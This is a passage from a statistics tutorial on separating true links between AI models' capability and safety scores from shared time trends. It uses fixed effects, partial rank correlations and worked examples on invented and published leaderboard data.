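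Economists had largely ignored the warning when Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often unrelated series would appear to be related. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and ran an ordinary regression of one walk on the other for each pair. A test at the 5% level should give a significant result in about five of the 100 regressions, but it did so in roughly three-quarters of them. The test statistic averaged 4.5 instead of the expected 0.8 or so, and they calculated that a researcher would need a value of 11.2, not the customary 2, for significance. With five unrelated walks as explanatory variables, the rate of false positives rose to 96%.

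When Granger and Newbold regressed the step-by-step changes on each other, the false-positive rate with one explanatory variable fell from 76% to 8%. They also cited a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962, in which a regression on the money stock and certain kinds of spending accounted for 99% of the variation in the level of consumption but none of the variation in its yearly changes. They recommended working with changes whenever a series closely resembles its own recent past, but said this would not solve every problem and suggested fitting both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

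More data does not help. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*, calculated how widely the correlation between two independent random walks spreads when the steps become infinitely fine, and the spread does not shrink to zero. Using ranks does not help either. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that the Spearman correlation keeps a standard deviation of about 0.47 however long the walks are. In their simulations with 2,000 steps, 37% of the Spearman correlations were larger than 0.5 in magnitude, against 40% for Pearson. At that length, the usual test treats any correlation beyond 0.044 as significant, and it rejected independence about 94% of the time. The correct threshold for random walks is 0.81. In AI comparisons, then, the Spearman correlation solves the problem of arbitrary units but not the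 problem of trends.

The problem is worse for AI than in the simulations. A random walk has no preferred direction, so half of the nonsense correlations are negative, and they would cancel out across many independent pairs. Capability scores have mostly risen, so where safety scores rise over the same years, the correlation will be positive nearly every time. Averaging over a dozen developers does not fix this if they all follow the same trend, because it cancels only what is particular to each developer.

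### The size of the capability trend

How much a shared trend matters depends on its size relative to the gaps between developers. For capability, the figures are good enough to make this comparison.

Part of the trend began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rise of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index dates from that month, while the best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 6 a year. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 6.7 points above the GPT-4o version released five weeks earlier. Other developers soon followed. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 6.6 points above the previous month's V3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, scored 7.5 above its predecessor. Each of these jumps equals about half a year of progress at the recent pace. Google's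 first attempt, a "thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained only about one point, so the shock was common to the industry but not equal for every developer. The equations ignore such differences by giving every developer the same g.

The gaps between developers are smaller. Among the models released by the beginning of August 2026, the best from Anthropic scored 162.5 and the best from OpenAI 161.7. The 0.8-point difference equals about three weeks of the trend, and the 90% ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely, so it is not clear which is ahead. Moonshot's best model scored 157.3 and Alibaba's 156.4. The best scores from Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI were all between 153.9 and 154.6. The eight developers' best scores span 8.6 points, or about seven months of the trend. DeepSeek's July 2026 model was about eight points behind the leader but scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro,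 which had set the record in November 2025.

Models do not hold the lead for long, either. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after March 2023, and no model since has held it for as long. Still, OpenAI made ten of the 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. A developer can therefore have a lasting advantage, but it is small compared with the progress of the whole industry.

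The best scores of the eight developers have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, or a variance of about 10. If models come out evenly over a study window, the formula for the variance of C shows that a trend of 14 points a year adds a variance of 16 over one year and 65 over two. The trend therefore adds more variance than the differences between these developers once the window is longer than about nine and a half months, and about six times as much over two years. This calculation uses only each developer's best model. Developers also sell small, cheap models, whose scores can be much lower for reasons unrelated to release date. GPT-5.5 Instant came out 12 days after GPT-5.5 and scored 15 points lower, a difference of more than a year's progress. The trend therefore accounts for a smaller share of the variance in a table that mixes large and small models.

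Zhu's capability scale covers models of all sizes, and across the 757 with known release dates, the Spearman correlation between capability and date is 0.88. Zhu reports this as a check on the scale but calls it the least informative one, because almost any competent measure of capability would pass. Capability scores largely track release date, so anything else that has changed steadily since 2023 will correlate with them, which complicates comparisons of safety and capability.

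How strong a correlation should the trend alone produce? If the lasting and random parts of the two scores are unrelated, so that Cov(a, b) and Cov(u, v) are both zero, the equations imply a simple product:

correlation of C and S = (correlation of C and F) × (correlation of S and F)

In the invented data, the correlations with the year are 0.98 for capability and 0.93 for safety. Their product is 0.91, slightly above the actual 0.89 because Cov(u, v) is slightly negative. For real models, we can use the 0.88 for capability and, for safety, the 0.61 correlation with release date from the study of robotic health attendants, with scores oriented so that higher means safer. The product is 0.54, so a correlation of about 0.5 between capability and safety, in a set of models from several years, is roughly what one would expect from release dates alone. This estimate is rough because the two figures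 come from different sets of models and the product rule holds only approximately for ranks.

The figure for safety is also the less certain of the two, because safety does not improve with time on every test, as the mixed results of the nine successor models showed. On a benchmark where d is zero, the trend adds nothing to the covariance, but it still spreads the models out along the capability axis and so pulls the pooled slope towards zero. Where d is negative, the trend produces a negative correlation, and a reader of the scatter plot might conclude that capability makes models dangerous. The evidence for that conclusion would be no better than the evidence for the opposite one.

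## Removing the trend with time effects

A shared trend moves every developer's score in the same period, so it drops out of any comparison between developers within that period. The simplest way to use this fact is to subtract each period's average from the scores of that period. A regression with one term per period does the same job:

S_it = α_i + τ_t + β × C_it + e_it

The time effect τ_t absorbs whatever is common to all developers in period t, and the developer effect α_i absorbs whatever is constant about developer i. The slope on capability is β. An analyst can include either set of effects, both, or neither, and the choice can change the sign of β.

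### Four slopes from nine observations

The three invented developers X, Y and Z had a pooled slope of 0.47. Their yearly averages were 50, 60 and 70 for capability and 40, 45 and 50 for safety. Subtracting these averages leaves the following pairs, with capability first and safety second.

| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Y | (−1, −1) | (0, −2) | (1, −3) |
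| Z | (−2, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−3, 2) |

The slope is the sum of the products from multiplying the two numbers in each of the nine pairs, divided by the sum of the squared capability numbers. The products add up to −6 and the squares to 30, so the slope with time effects is −0.2.

With developer effects, we subtract each developer's own three-year average instead. X averaged 62 on capability and 46 on safety, so its pairs become (−9, −6), (−1, 1) and (10, 5). Over all three developers, the products sum to 294 and the squares to 606, so the slope is 0.49.

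To include both effects, we subtract each developer's average from its pairs in the table. X's pairs average (2, 1), so they become (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). Y and Z end up with the same three pairs in a different order. The products add up to −6 again, but the squares add up to only 6, so the slope is −1.

| Terms included | Sum of products | Sum of squares | Slope | Question the slope answers |
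|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 294 | 630 | 0.47 | Do higher capability and higher safety go together, whoever made the model and whenever? |
| Developer effects | 294 | 606 | 0.49 | Has each developer's safety risen as its own capability rose? |
| Time effects | −6 | 30 | −0.2 | In a given year, are the more capable developers safer? |
| Both | −6 | 6 | −1 | When a developer gains more capability than the others, does it also gain more safety? |

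Developer effects alone do not remove the trend, because changes within each developer include changes shared across the industry in the same years. Comparing models with their predecessors has the same weakness, so the differences within the nine successor pairs in the study of constraint violations still include any shared trend.

The slope of −0.2 is a weighted average of two slopes. Across the developers' three-year averages, capability and safety are unrelated, so the slope is 0, and this comparison accounts for 24 of the 30 units in the sum of squares. The other 6 come from the comparison with both effects, where the slope is −1. With real data, including only time effects gives a similar mixture, usually dominated by the lasting differences between developers. That is fine for a customer choosing a supplier, but predicting what the next, more capable model will be like requires both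 effects.

The −1 is easiest to see in the yearly gains. When a developer gained 11 points of capability, it gained 4 of safety, and when it gained 8 of capability, it gained 7 of safety, so 3 more points of capability came with 3 fewer of safety. Real data would be noisier. The subtraction also leaves little variation in capability. Suppose each capability score contains random error with a standard deviation of half a point. That error makes up about 0.3% of the variation in the raw scores, but about a sixth of the variation left after both subtractions. Random error in the capability score pulls the slope towards zero, so a regression with both effects can miss a relationship that the pooled regression would show.

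### Windows, dates and differences

Models come out on scattered dates, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a period. The usual choice is a release window, such as a quarter or half a year. Leaderboards rarely use release windows. According to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, a leaderboard that ranks models released months apart ranks them largely along an axis that tracks release date, whereas a buyer choosing between models released around the same time needs a comparison within one window.

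Narrower windows remove more of the trend. At the recent pace, with releases spread evenly, the trend accounts for roughly 9% of the variance in the leading developers' best capability scores in a quarterly window, 29% in a half-yearly window and 62% in a yearly one. Yearly time effects leave most of the problem unsolved unless the analyst also adds release date to the regression.

Narrow windows, however, leave fewer independent comparisons. Each time effect uses up one observation, so 24 models spread over two years leave 16 independent comparisons with quarterly windows, 20 with half-yearly windows and 22 with yearly ones. If a developer is alone in its quarter, its scores equal the quarter's averages, so its pair becomes (0, 0) and contributes nothing. If two developers release in a quarter, only the gap between them remains, and anything peculiar to either one affects that gap in full.

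Periods with few developers also distort the average. If only permissive developers release in some quarter, the average safety score for that quarter is low, and subtracting it makes those developers look ordinary. Developer effects help because they also compare each developer with itself. But when some developers skip periods, subtracting period averages and developer averages in turn no longer gives the right slope, so the analyst has to fit both sets of effects at once.

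A second approach is to regress capability and safety separately on release date, without dividing time into windows, and then relate the two sets of residuals. This uses one degree of freedom for the trend instead of one per period, which matters in a small sample. In the nine observations it gives −0.2, the same as time effects, because the yearly averages happen to lie on a straight line.

Subtracting a straight line leaves part of the trend in the data when the trend is not linear. Suppose that average capability over three years is 50, 50 and 65 and average safety is 40, 40 and 47.5, because one event in the third year raised both. The best-fitting straight lines leave residuals of 2.5, −5 and 2.5 for capability and 1.25, −2.5 and 1.25 for safety. These residuals correlate perfectly, although they contain no information about differences between developers. The arrival of reasoning models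 in late 2024 was an event of this kind for capability, so a straight line through several years of models describes the trend poorly.

First differences are the third variant. The analyst replaces each score with its change since the developer's previous period, which removes everything constant about the developer. This worked well for Granger and Newbold's random walks. But AI scores mostly rise, and differencing turns a steady rise into a constant added to every change. The nine observations give six changes, which average 10 for capability and 5 for safety. A line fitted to those six points has a slope of −1 if the regression includes an intercept, which absorbs the constant. Without an intercept, the slope is 0.47 because the trend still affects it. A separate intercept for each period also handles a trend that speeds up or slows down.

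Differences have two further drawbacks. Each one contains the random error of two scores, and if a developer skips a period, its next difference covers twice as much time and includes twice the trend.

### Benchmarks that run out of room

All of these methods assume that the trend adds the same number of points to every developer's score. A test with a maximum score breaks this assumption. In research that Zhu cites, nearly half of sixty benchmarks had saturated, meaning models had become too good for the test to tell them apart, and older benchmarks were more often saturated.

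Suppose two developers score 0.50 and 0.90 on a safety test, and a common shock improves both by one unit of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), a scale with no ceiling. The first developer's score rises to 0.73 and the second's to 0.96. Subtracting the period average then makes the first developer appear to improve faster. If the second developer also gained more capability over the same period, the regression with both effects will show a negative relationship between capability and safety that comes entirely from the ceiling. Once nearly all developers score close to the maximum, later periods contribute almost nothing to the estimated slope, which then depends on the earlier models.

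Analysts can convert scores to log-odds before subtracting anything. This works in the middle of the scale but badly at the ends, because the log-odds of a perfect score are infinite. Analysts would have to drop GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which both scored 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live*, or assign them arbitrary values. A harder test solves the problem better than any formula, but the older models then have to take it too.

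### What two studies found when they adjusted

Zhu's study is the most careful attempt so far to remove the effect of release date from a set of benchmark scores. Zhu saved a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and kept 421 model configurations with scores on at least eight benchmarks. The main analysis used twelve benchmarks, including four "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid work. The main results rest on only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

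The method is the regression on release date described above, applied to every benchmark. Zhu standardised each benchmark, regressed it on date, and ran a factor analysis before and after. Factor analysis resembles the principal component analysis that Ren and colleagues used, but it sets aside the variation that belongs to one benchmark alone and looks only at the variation that benchmarks share, called the common variance. For any two benchmarks j and k, the adjustment changes their covariance by a simple amount:

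covariance after = covariance before − b_j × b_k × Var(date)

Here b_j and b_k are the slopes of the two benchmarks on date. The subtracted term is g × d × Var(F), the trend's contribution to the pooled covariance, with date used in place of F.

Before the adjustment, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on it (R² = 0.505). After the adjustment, the factor's share was 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15 that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for success, so Zhu reported the test as failed. Missing the threshold matters less than the uncertainty in the estimate, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, which is consistent with no drop at all.

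The result also depends on what counts as one observation. With one row per base model, 89 models remained, the first factor's share started at 90.2%, and the adjustment lowered it by 24.1 points. Removing only seven rows to get this version changed the starting share by nearly 16 points, which is a reason not to put much weight on either version's figures.

Zhu also adjusted for training compute on the 58 models for which it was known. Adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that later models are also larger, so the two variables split the variance they have in common. But adding a variable to a regression can never increase the unexplained variation in a benchmark. The drop can still be smaller because the statistic is a share of the remaining variation, and that share can rise while the total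 falls. The share is therefore a poor measure of how much of the trend the adjustment removed.

In the same study, Zhu predicted scores on each economic benchmark for models not used to fit the prediction. Release timing and model scale alone accounted for about 46% of the variation, and a plain average of the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77%. So timing and scale predict a good deal about a model's scores, but models of the same age and size still differ in ways that are consistent across benchmarks.

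Zhu modelled the date adjustment on the size adjustment in Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns used 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, and 19 reasoning and language tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the parameter count and subtracted the predicted accuracy. The curves accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the task. Adjusting for size lowered the average Spearman correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the agreement between tasks remained.

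Kearns goes further and concludes that the single general factor was an illusion produced by size. A plain factor analysis gave one factor with 72% of the common variance, while Kearns's proposed model gave two large ones with 41% and 36%. But the thesis's own results point to a different cause. The proposed model both added parameter count and converted the scores to a form of log-odds. Converting the scores without adding parameter count also gave factors of 41% and 37%, so the conversion split the factor, not the adjustment for size. Zhu first attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to adjusting for scale, and based the 15-point threshold on it, but corrected this reading in the published paper.

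Adjusting for size leaves in any improvement from newer data or better training at the same size, while adjusting for date leaves in the difference between a large and a small model released in the same month. Zhu had little choice but to adjust for date, because leading developers rarely publish parameter counts. Including size or an earlier score directly in the regression is a separate method with its own difficulties.

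The two studies measure how much of the agreement between capability tests is associated with date or size. Neither includes a safety benchmark, which Kearns lists among the limitations. How much of the agreement between capability and safety is associated with date is still an open question for the leading models, although the same method could be used without change.

### When developers respond unequally

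Time effects subtract the same amount from every developer's score in a given period. *Interactive, Grouped and Non-separable Fixed Effects* (Ditzen and Karavias, 2025), a guide to newer panel data methods, describes this as the main restriction of the standard approach, because common shocks rarely affect everyone equally. For example, the first reasoning models raised OpenAI's capability score far more than Google's.

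To see the consequence, give each developer its own loading, meaning its own response to the shared trend:

C_it = a_i + g_i × F_t + u_it

S_it = b_i + d_i × F_t + v_it

As before, capability has no effect on safety. Subtracting the period average removes mean(g) × F_t from the first equation and mean(d) × F_t from the second. Subtracting the developer average then removes a_i and b_i. What is left, apart from luck, is

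capability: [g_i − mean(g)] × [F_t − mean(F)]

safety: [d_i − mean(d)] × [F_t − mean(F)]

Both lines contain the same trend. If every developer appears in every period and luck is unrelated to the loadings, the covariance between them is

Cov(g, d) × Var(F) + a term for luck

With equal loadings, Cov(g, d) is zero and the method works. Otherwise the first term remains, and it grows with the length of the study because Var(F) does. Suppose capability has no effect on safety, and three developers gain 8, 10 and 12 points of capability a year and 3, 5 and 7 points of safety, with no random variation. A regression with developer and time effects gives a slope of exactly 1 and a perfect correlation. If the safety gains are 7, 5 and 3 instead, the slope is −1.

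A similar effect appears in the nine observations. Y gained 11 points of capability and 4 of safety a year, while X and Z each gained 9.5 and 5.5, and these different rates account for half of the −6 in the sum of products. Giving each developer its own straight-line trend would address this, but it would mean estimating eight quantities from nine observations. It would also assume that each developer's response to the trend is a straight line over time, which would not hold for a sudden event like the arrival of reasoning models.

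Econometricians have two better-known remedies. Pesaran (2006), in *Estimation and Inference in Large Heterogeneous Panels with a Multifactor Error Structure*, uses averages across units (here, developers) as a stand-in for the trend. The average of the capability equation in period t is

average of C in period t = mean(a) + mean(g) × F_t + average luck

With many developers, the luck averages out to nearly nothing, and the average becomes F_t on a different scale. The analyst therefore adds the period averages of capability and safety to the regression and lets each developer have its own coefficients on them:

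S_it = α_i + β × C_it + κ_i × (average of C in t) + δ_i × (average of S in t) + e_it

The coefficients κ_i and δ_i account for the unequal loadings, and ordinary regression software can fit the equation. Pesaran (2005) notes in an earlier working paper with the same title that if the loadings are equal, subtracting period averages is enough to remove the trend.

The first requirement is to have at least as many averages as there are separate trends for them to stand in for. One capability score and one safety score give two averages, but compute, copied safety techniques and regulation could already be three separate trends. Ditzen and Karavias suggest adding averages of other variables that the same trends affect, and direct measurements of the trends where they exist.

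The second demand is harder to meet. Each developer has its own three coefficients, so the model perfectly fits any developer that appears in only three periods, and that developer provides no information about β. In Pesaran's simulations, one version of the method had the right rate of false positives with as few as 30 units and 20 periods. About 15 quarters have passed since OpenAI released GPT-4, most developers skip some of them, and a typical comparison covers about a dozen developers. With so few developers, luck does not average out well, and the average meant to represent everyone else includes each developer's own luck.

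Bai (2009), in *Panel Data Models With Interactive Fixed Effects*, treats the trend and the loadings as unknowns to be estimated along with the slope. The analyst starts with a guess for β, subtracts β × C_it from the safety scores, and uses principal components to estimate the trend as the main pattern that the remainders share across developers. The analyst then removes the trend and its loadings from the scores, estimates β again, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing. This method places fewer restrictions than Pesaran's on how the trend relates to capability, and Bai's supplement to the article extends it to panels with missing observations.

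Bai's results hold when both the number of units and the number of periods are large. The analyst must choose how many trends to allow, and choosing too many does little harm in a big sample. But Ditzen and Karavias cite one application in which the estimated number of trends ranged from one to nine, and another, with 207 units and 33 periods, in which the estimation cycle never converged. With a dozen developers and a few quarters, the procedure would probably treat some of the luck as a trend, and whether it removed that luck would depend on the starting guess.

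Pesaran's original theory also assumes that F_t fluctuates around a stable level, but growth in training compute looks more like a random walk. *Panels with Nonstationary Multifactor Error Structures* (Kapetanios, Pesaran and Yamagata, 2009) extends the theory to trends of that kind. The extension removes this objection but doesn't reduce the amount of data the method needs.

Ditzen and Karavias also describe methods for small panels. One is a variant of Pesaran's method that works with a small, fixed set of units, such as the G7 countries, by averaging over time instead of across units. It needs a long record, which AI developers do not have. Another assumes that units fall into a few groups, each with its own trend. An analyst might give developers of open-weight models and developers of closed models separate time effects. This is feasible with a dozen developers if at least two from each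 group release models in most periods. If the loadings also differ within a group, these time effects will not remove all of the trend.

The guide's general advice is to include unequal loadings when in doubt, because leaving them out can give a wrong answer however much data there is, while including them needlessly only makes the estimate less precise. That is good advice for economists with hundreds of firms, but with so few AI developers, the estimate may become too imprecise to be useful. A more modest option is to keep the study short. The leftover term is proportional to Var(F), so it is a quarter as large over one year as over two, provided the loadings stay the same.

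### Real progress goes too

Now suppose that capability does improve safety, with β = 0.5, and that nothing else about the trend affects safety. This fits the yearly averages in the nine observations exactly. But time effects absorb the whole industry-wide improvement in safety, so the regression can estimate β only from the small differences between developers within each year.

In principle, a regression with time effects can still detect a link between capability and safety, because a developer that is ahead on capability should also be ahead on safety if the two are linked. But the estimate is much less precise. If safety scores contain random error with a standard deviation of two points, the standard error of the slope is 0.08 without any effects, 0.37 with time effects, and 0.82 with both time and developer effects. The regression would easily detect a true slope of 0.5 in the first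 case but would usually miss it in the last. An analyst who finds "no significant relationship after controlling for time" in such data has learned almost nothing about whether scale makes models safer.

Some effects of scale would not show up as differences between developers even in a large sample. If one developer's very capable model makes it possible to produce better safety training data, and the developer publishes the method or sells access to the model, competitors of every size become safer in the same period. Scale caused the improvement, but all developers share it, so it is included in τ_t. The same happens if all developers increase their compute at the same rate, because no developer pulls ahead of the others and the regression has no differences to compare.

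Zhu makes this point about capability tests. The date adjustment "does not treat time as noise", because later models have newer data, algorithms and training methods, so the part of the scores that follows the date includes real progress. Separating that progress from changes in the testing would require testing an older and a newer model at the same time under the same conditions, which Zhu says a leaderboard cannot do. Even that test would not show which of the many differences between the two models caused the difference in their scores.

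A sensible analysis reports the slope both without time effects (pooled) and with them (adjusted), and gives an interval for each. If the pooled slope is 0.5 and the adjusted slope is 0 with an interval from −0.1 to 0.1, differences in capability between contemporary developers are not associated with differences in safety, and the pooled slope came mostly from the trend. If the adjusted interval is instead −1.6 to 1.6, the result is compatible with no effect, an effect as large as the pooled slope, and an equally large effect in the opposite direction.

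## Controlling for capability, size and earlier scores

Time effects remove everything that developers share in a period, including things nobody has measured. With a baseline control, the analyst instead picks one measured variable that could distort the comparison, such as model size, and compares the safety scores of models with similar values of it.

Analysts use two kinds of baseline. One is a measure of capability or size for the same model, and the other is the developer's previous score on the same test. Let Z_it be whatever the analyst wants to study, for example whether developer i publishes its models' weights. The two regressions are

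S_it = a + b × Z_it + c × C_it + e_it

S_it = a + b × Z_it + ρ × S_i,t−1 + e_it

In the upper equation, b is the difference in safety between models of equal capability. In the lower one, b is the difference between developers whose previous models were equally safe, and ρ is the carry-over, the share of a lead that lasts from one model to the next. If ρ is 1, a developer keeps its whole lead, and if ρ is 0, the previous score doesn't help predict the next one.

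### Partial rank correlation

Researchers who prefer ranks to raw scores can use a partial rank correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree among models that are alike on a third variable. It takes four steps:

1. Rank all models on capability, on safety and on the control, giving tied models their average rank.
2. Regress the capability ranks on the control's ranks and keep the residuals.
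3. Do the same for the safety ranks.
4. Take the Pearson correlation of the two sets of residuals.

The nine invented observations from developers X, Y and Z illustrate the steps, with year as the control. The three observations in each year tie, so the three years get ranks 2, 5 and 8.

| Developer | Capability rank, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Safety rank, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
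| X | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Y | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Z | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

In capability, X is always one place above its year's level, Y is at that level, and Z is one place below, so their residuals are 1, 0 and −1. X's safety residuals add up to 1.5 and Z's to 2, so the products of the paired capability and safety residuals sum to −0.5. The partial rank correlation is −0.07, compared with an ordinary rank correlation of 0.87.

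With a single control, a formula gives the same answer from three ordinary rank correlations:

partial correlation of C and S = (r_CS − r_CD × r_SD) / √[(1 − r_CD²) × (1 − r_SD²)]

D is the control, here the year. The numerator subtracts the correlation that the trend alone would produce from the observed correlation. In the example, this gives 0.870 − 0.879. With nine observations and one control, the standard error is about 0.38, so the partial correlation of −0.07 is compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction.

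The method assumes that the ranks are linearly related. If safety first improves and then worsens as models grow, a regression on size ranks leaves most of that pattern in the residuals, so the analyst has not really controlled for size.

### Size and date in a simulated patient room

Nakao and Takemoto controlled for size and date together in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, their study of 72 models. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. The researchers gave it 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged every response against the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. The violation rate, which is the share of responses that broke at least one principle, averaged 54.4% and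 had a correlation of −0.61 with release date.

Larger models also tended to be safer. Among the 46 open-weight models, the violation rate had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the number of parameters. To separate size from date, the researchers fitted a regression to 45 of these models, from four families, with a random intercept for each family. Like a developer effect, a random intercept gives each family its own starting level, but it also assumes that the levels come from one bell curve, whose width the regression estimates.

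| Term | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Size (logarithm of parameter count) | −0.105 | −0.154 to −0.055 |
| Release date | −0.130 | −0.176 to −0.085 |
| Variance between families | below 0.001 | not reported |

Size and date each predict safety when the other is held fixed. Each slope is the change in the violation rate for a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor. The violation rate is about 10.5 percentage points lower for a model one standard deviation larger than another of the same date, and 13 points lower for a model one standard deviation newer than another of the same size.

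The estimated variance between families was effectively zero. Nakao and Takemoto concluded that size and recency largely explain the differences between open-weight families, leaving little for family-specific training to explain. They called this conclusion suggestive because they had only four families. Their caution is justified for other reasons too.

The variance between families is estimated from only four families. With about eleven models per family and a residual variance of 0.022, chance alone moves a family's average by about 4.5 points. The estimate is roughly the observed spread of the four averages minus the spread expected from chance, or zero if nothing remains. Suppose the true family levels had a standard deviation of 5 points, so that two families typically differed by five or six. In a simplified design with four families of equal size, the estimate would still be zero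 more than a quarter of the time. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be zero about one time in twelve. A zero estimate is therefore evidence against very large differences between these families but not against moderate ones. The researchers got zero again when they repeated the analysis on all 12,150 individual responses, but that analysis still included only four families.

The regression also leaves out the models that differ most from the rest, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their proprietary models. Average violation rates were 13.5% for Claude, 28.0% for Gemini and 36.9% for GPT, compared with 63.4% for Qwen, 64.4% for Gemma and 80.7% for Llama. The data do not show whether size and date would explain the gap between Claude and Llama.

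Even among the open-weight models, family and date overlap. Meta's own Llama models in the study all date from 2024, while the Qwen and Gemma models continue into 2026. If Meta trained its models to be more permissive, the regression would attribute part of that choice's effect to age. Once the family variance is zero, the regression becomes an ordinary one that ignores families, so it does not correct for this. Families also don't correspond exactly to developers, because the study includes medical models that other organisations built on Llama and Qwen.

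### When the control is noisy

*Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (2024) criticises the common claim that a variable cannot have biased a result because the researchers controlled for it. A badly measured variable can still bias the result, because holding a noisy measure fixed does not hold the real quantity fixed.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrated this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and neither affects the other. Over 120 simulated days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot the day felt reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. In 10,000 repetitions of the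 simulation, a significant false association remained 92% of the time after controlling for the ratings.

The size of the leftover follows from the formula for a partial correlation. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from the real quantity rather than from noise. If the real quantity accounts for the whole association between C and S, and the measure of it has reliability λ, then the numerator becomes

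(1 − λ) × r_CD × r_SD

where the two correlations are those with the real quantity. The heat ratings had a reliability of 0.4, so 60% of the spurious covariance survived the control.

Release date measures an AI model's age exactly, but it is an imperfect measure of the underlying trend. From release dates alone, we expected a correlation of about 0.54 between capability and safety. If date measures the trend with a reliability of 0.8, which would be good by the standards of psychology, the formula gives a partial correlation of about 0.21 after controlling for date, even when capability has no effect on safety. With 72 models, the standard error is 0.12 and most analysts would report no clear relationship, but with 400 models it is 0.05 and they would report a highly significant one.

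More data makes this error more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated false-positive rates for tests that should be wrong 5% of the time. With a reliability of 0.4, 300 observations and correlations of 0.4, the rate was 19%. With 30,000 observations it was 76%, even with correlations of only 0.2. As the sample grows, the test gets better at detecting the association that the control failed to remove. Scoring more models on a leaderboard therefore does not make up for a poor control variable.

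A better measure helps, and so does averaging several measures whose errors are unrelated. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that include the measurement error. These models require an estimate of how large the error is.

### The previous model as a baseline

The largest panel of developers' successive models measures capability, not safety. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) examined whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. They used LMArena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. LMArena rates models separately in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and the researchers used eight of these categories.

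Each observation comes from a change of flagship, when a developer's top-rated model gives way to a new one. The panel has 106 such changes by 12 developers, and with eight categories each this makes 848 observations. For each one, the researchers calculated the gap between the best rival and the outgoing model, and the improvement from the outgoing model to the new one. They then fitted

improvement = developer-category effect + category-quarter effect + β × gap + error

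The estimate of β was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12. If a developer was 10 points further behind than usual in a category, its next flagship improved 4.8 points more in that category. The slope was positive for ten of the twelve developers.

Part of the link between a developer's gap to the leader and its next improvement would appear even if no developer paid attention to any other, because of **regression to the mean**. A score reflects both a developer's lasting level and luck. An unusually low score probably reflects some bad luck, and since luck does not carry over, the next score will tend to be closer to the developer's usual level. The problem is built into the calculation here, because both the gap and the improvement subtract the outgoing model's rating. If voters happened to underrate that model by 10 points, both would look 10 points larger.

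The researchers checked in two ways whether noise in the votes could explain the slope. LMArena publishes the sampling variance of each rating, so they subtracted its expected contribution from the regression, which lowered the slope only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 individual votes at random into halves and rated the same models separately on each half. Any apparent improvement between the halves is noise, and its slope on the gap averaged 0.10. Noise in the votes can therefore explain only a small part of the 0.48 slope.

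Luck can affect training as well as votes. A training run can turn out badly for mathematics, leaving the model really worse at it, and the next run will probably go better even if nobody is trying to catch up with a rival. Neither check accounts for this. Training luck also fits another result. When the researchers compared only the categories within a single release, the slope rose to 0.95, meaning that a model's unusual weak spots had almost vanished in its successor.

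They then split the gap into its two parts, the developer's own previous model and the strongest rival:

new rating = developer-category effect + quarter effect + ρ × previous rating + δ × rival's rating + error

If developers closed 48% of any gap, whatever its source, the coefficient on the previous rating (ρ) would be 0.52 and the rival's coefficient (δ) would be 0.48. The estimates were 0.363 for ρ and −0.078 for δ, with a standard error of 0.116 for δ. The 95% interval for δ runs from about −0.31 to 0.15, far below 0.48. A stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. Raman and colleagues conclude that developers improve where they were weak rather than where the competition is unusually strong, and that their data cannot identify the mechanism.

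The two regressions use different time terms because the best rival in a given category and quarter is nearly the same model for every developer. A category-quarter effect absorbs whatever all developers have in common in that category and quarter, so it would absorb almost all of the variation in the rival's rating. Only small differences would remain, for instance because the leader's best rival is whoever comes second. With one effect per quarter for all categories, the analyst can still use differences between categories, since the leading score may rise faster in coding than in creative writing. But the regression no longer controls for anything else that affected one category in one quarter. A study of whether developers respond to the safest competitor would have the same difficulty, because that competitor's safety score is the same for nearly every developer in a given period.

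### Nickell bias

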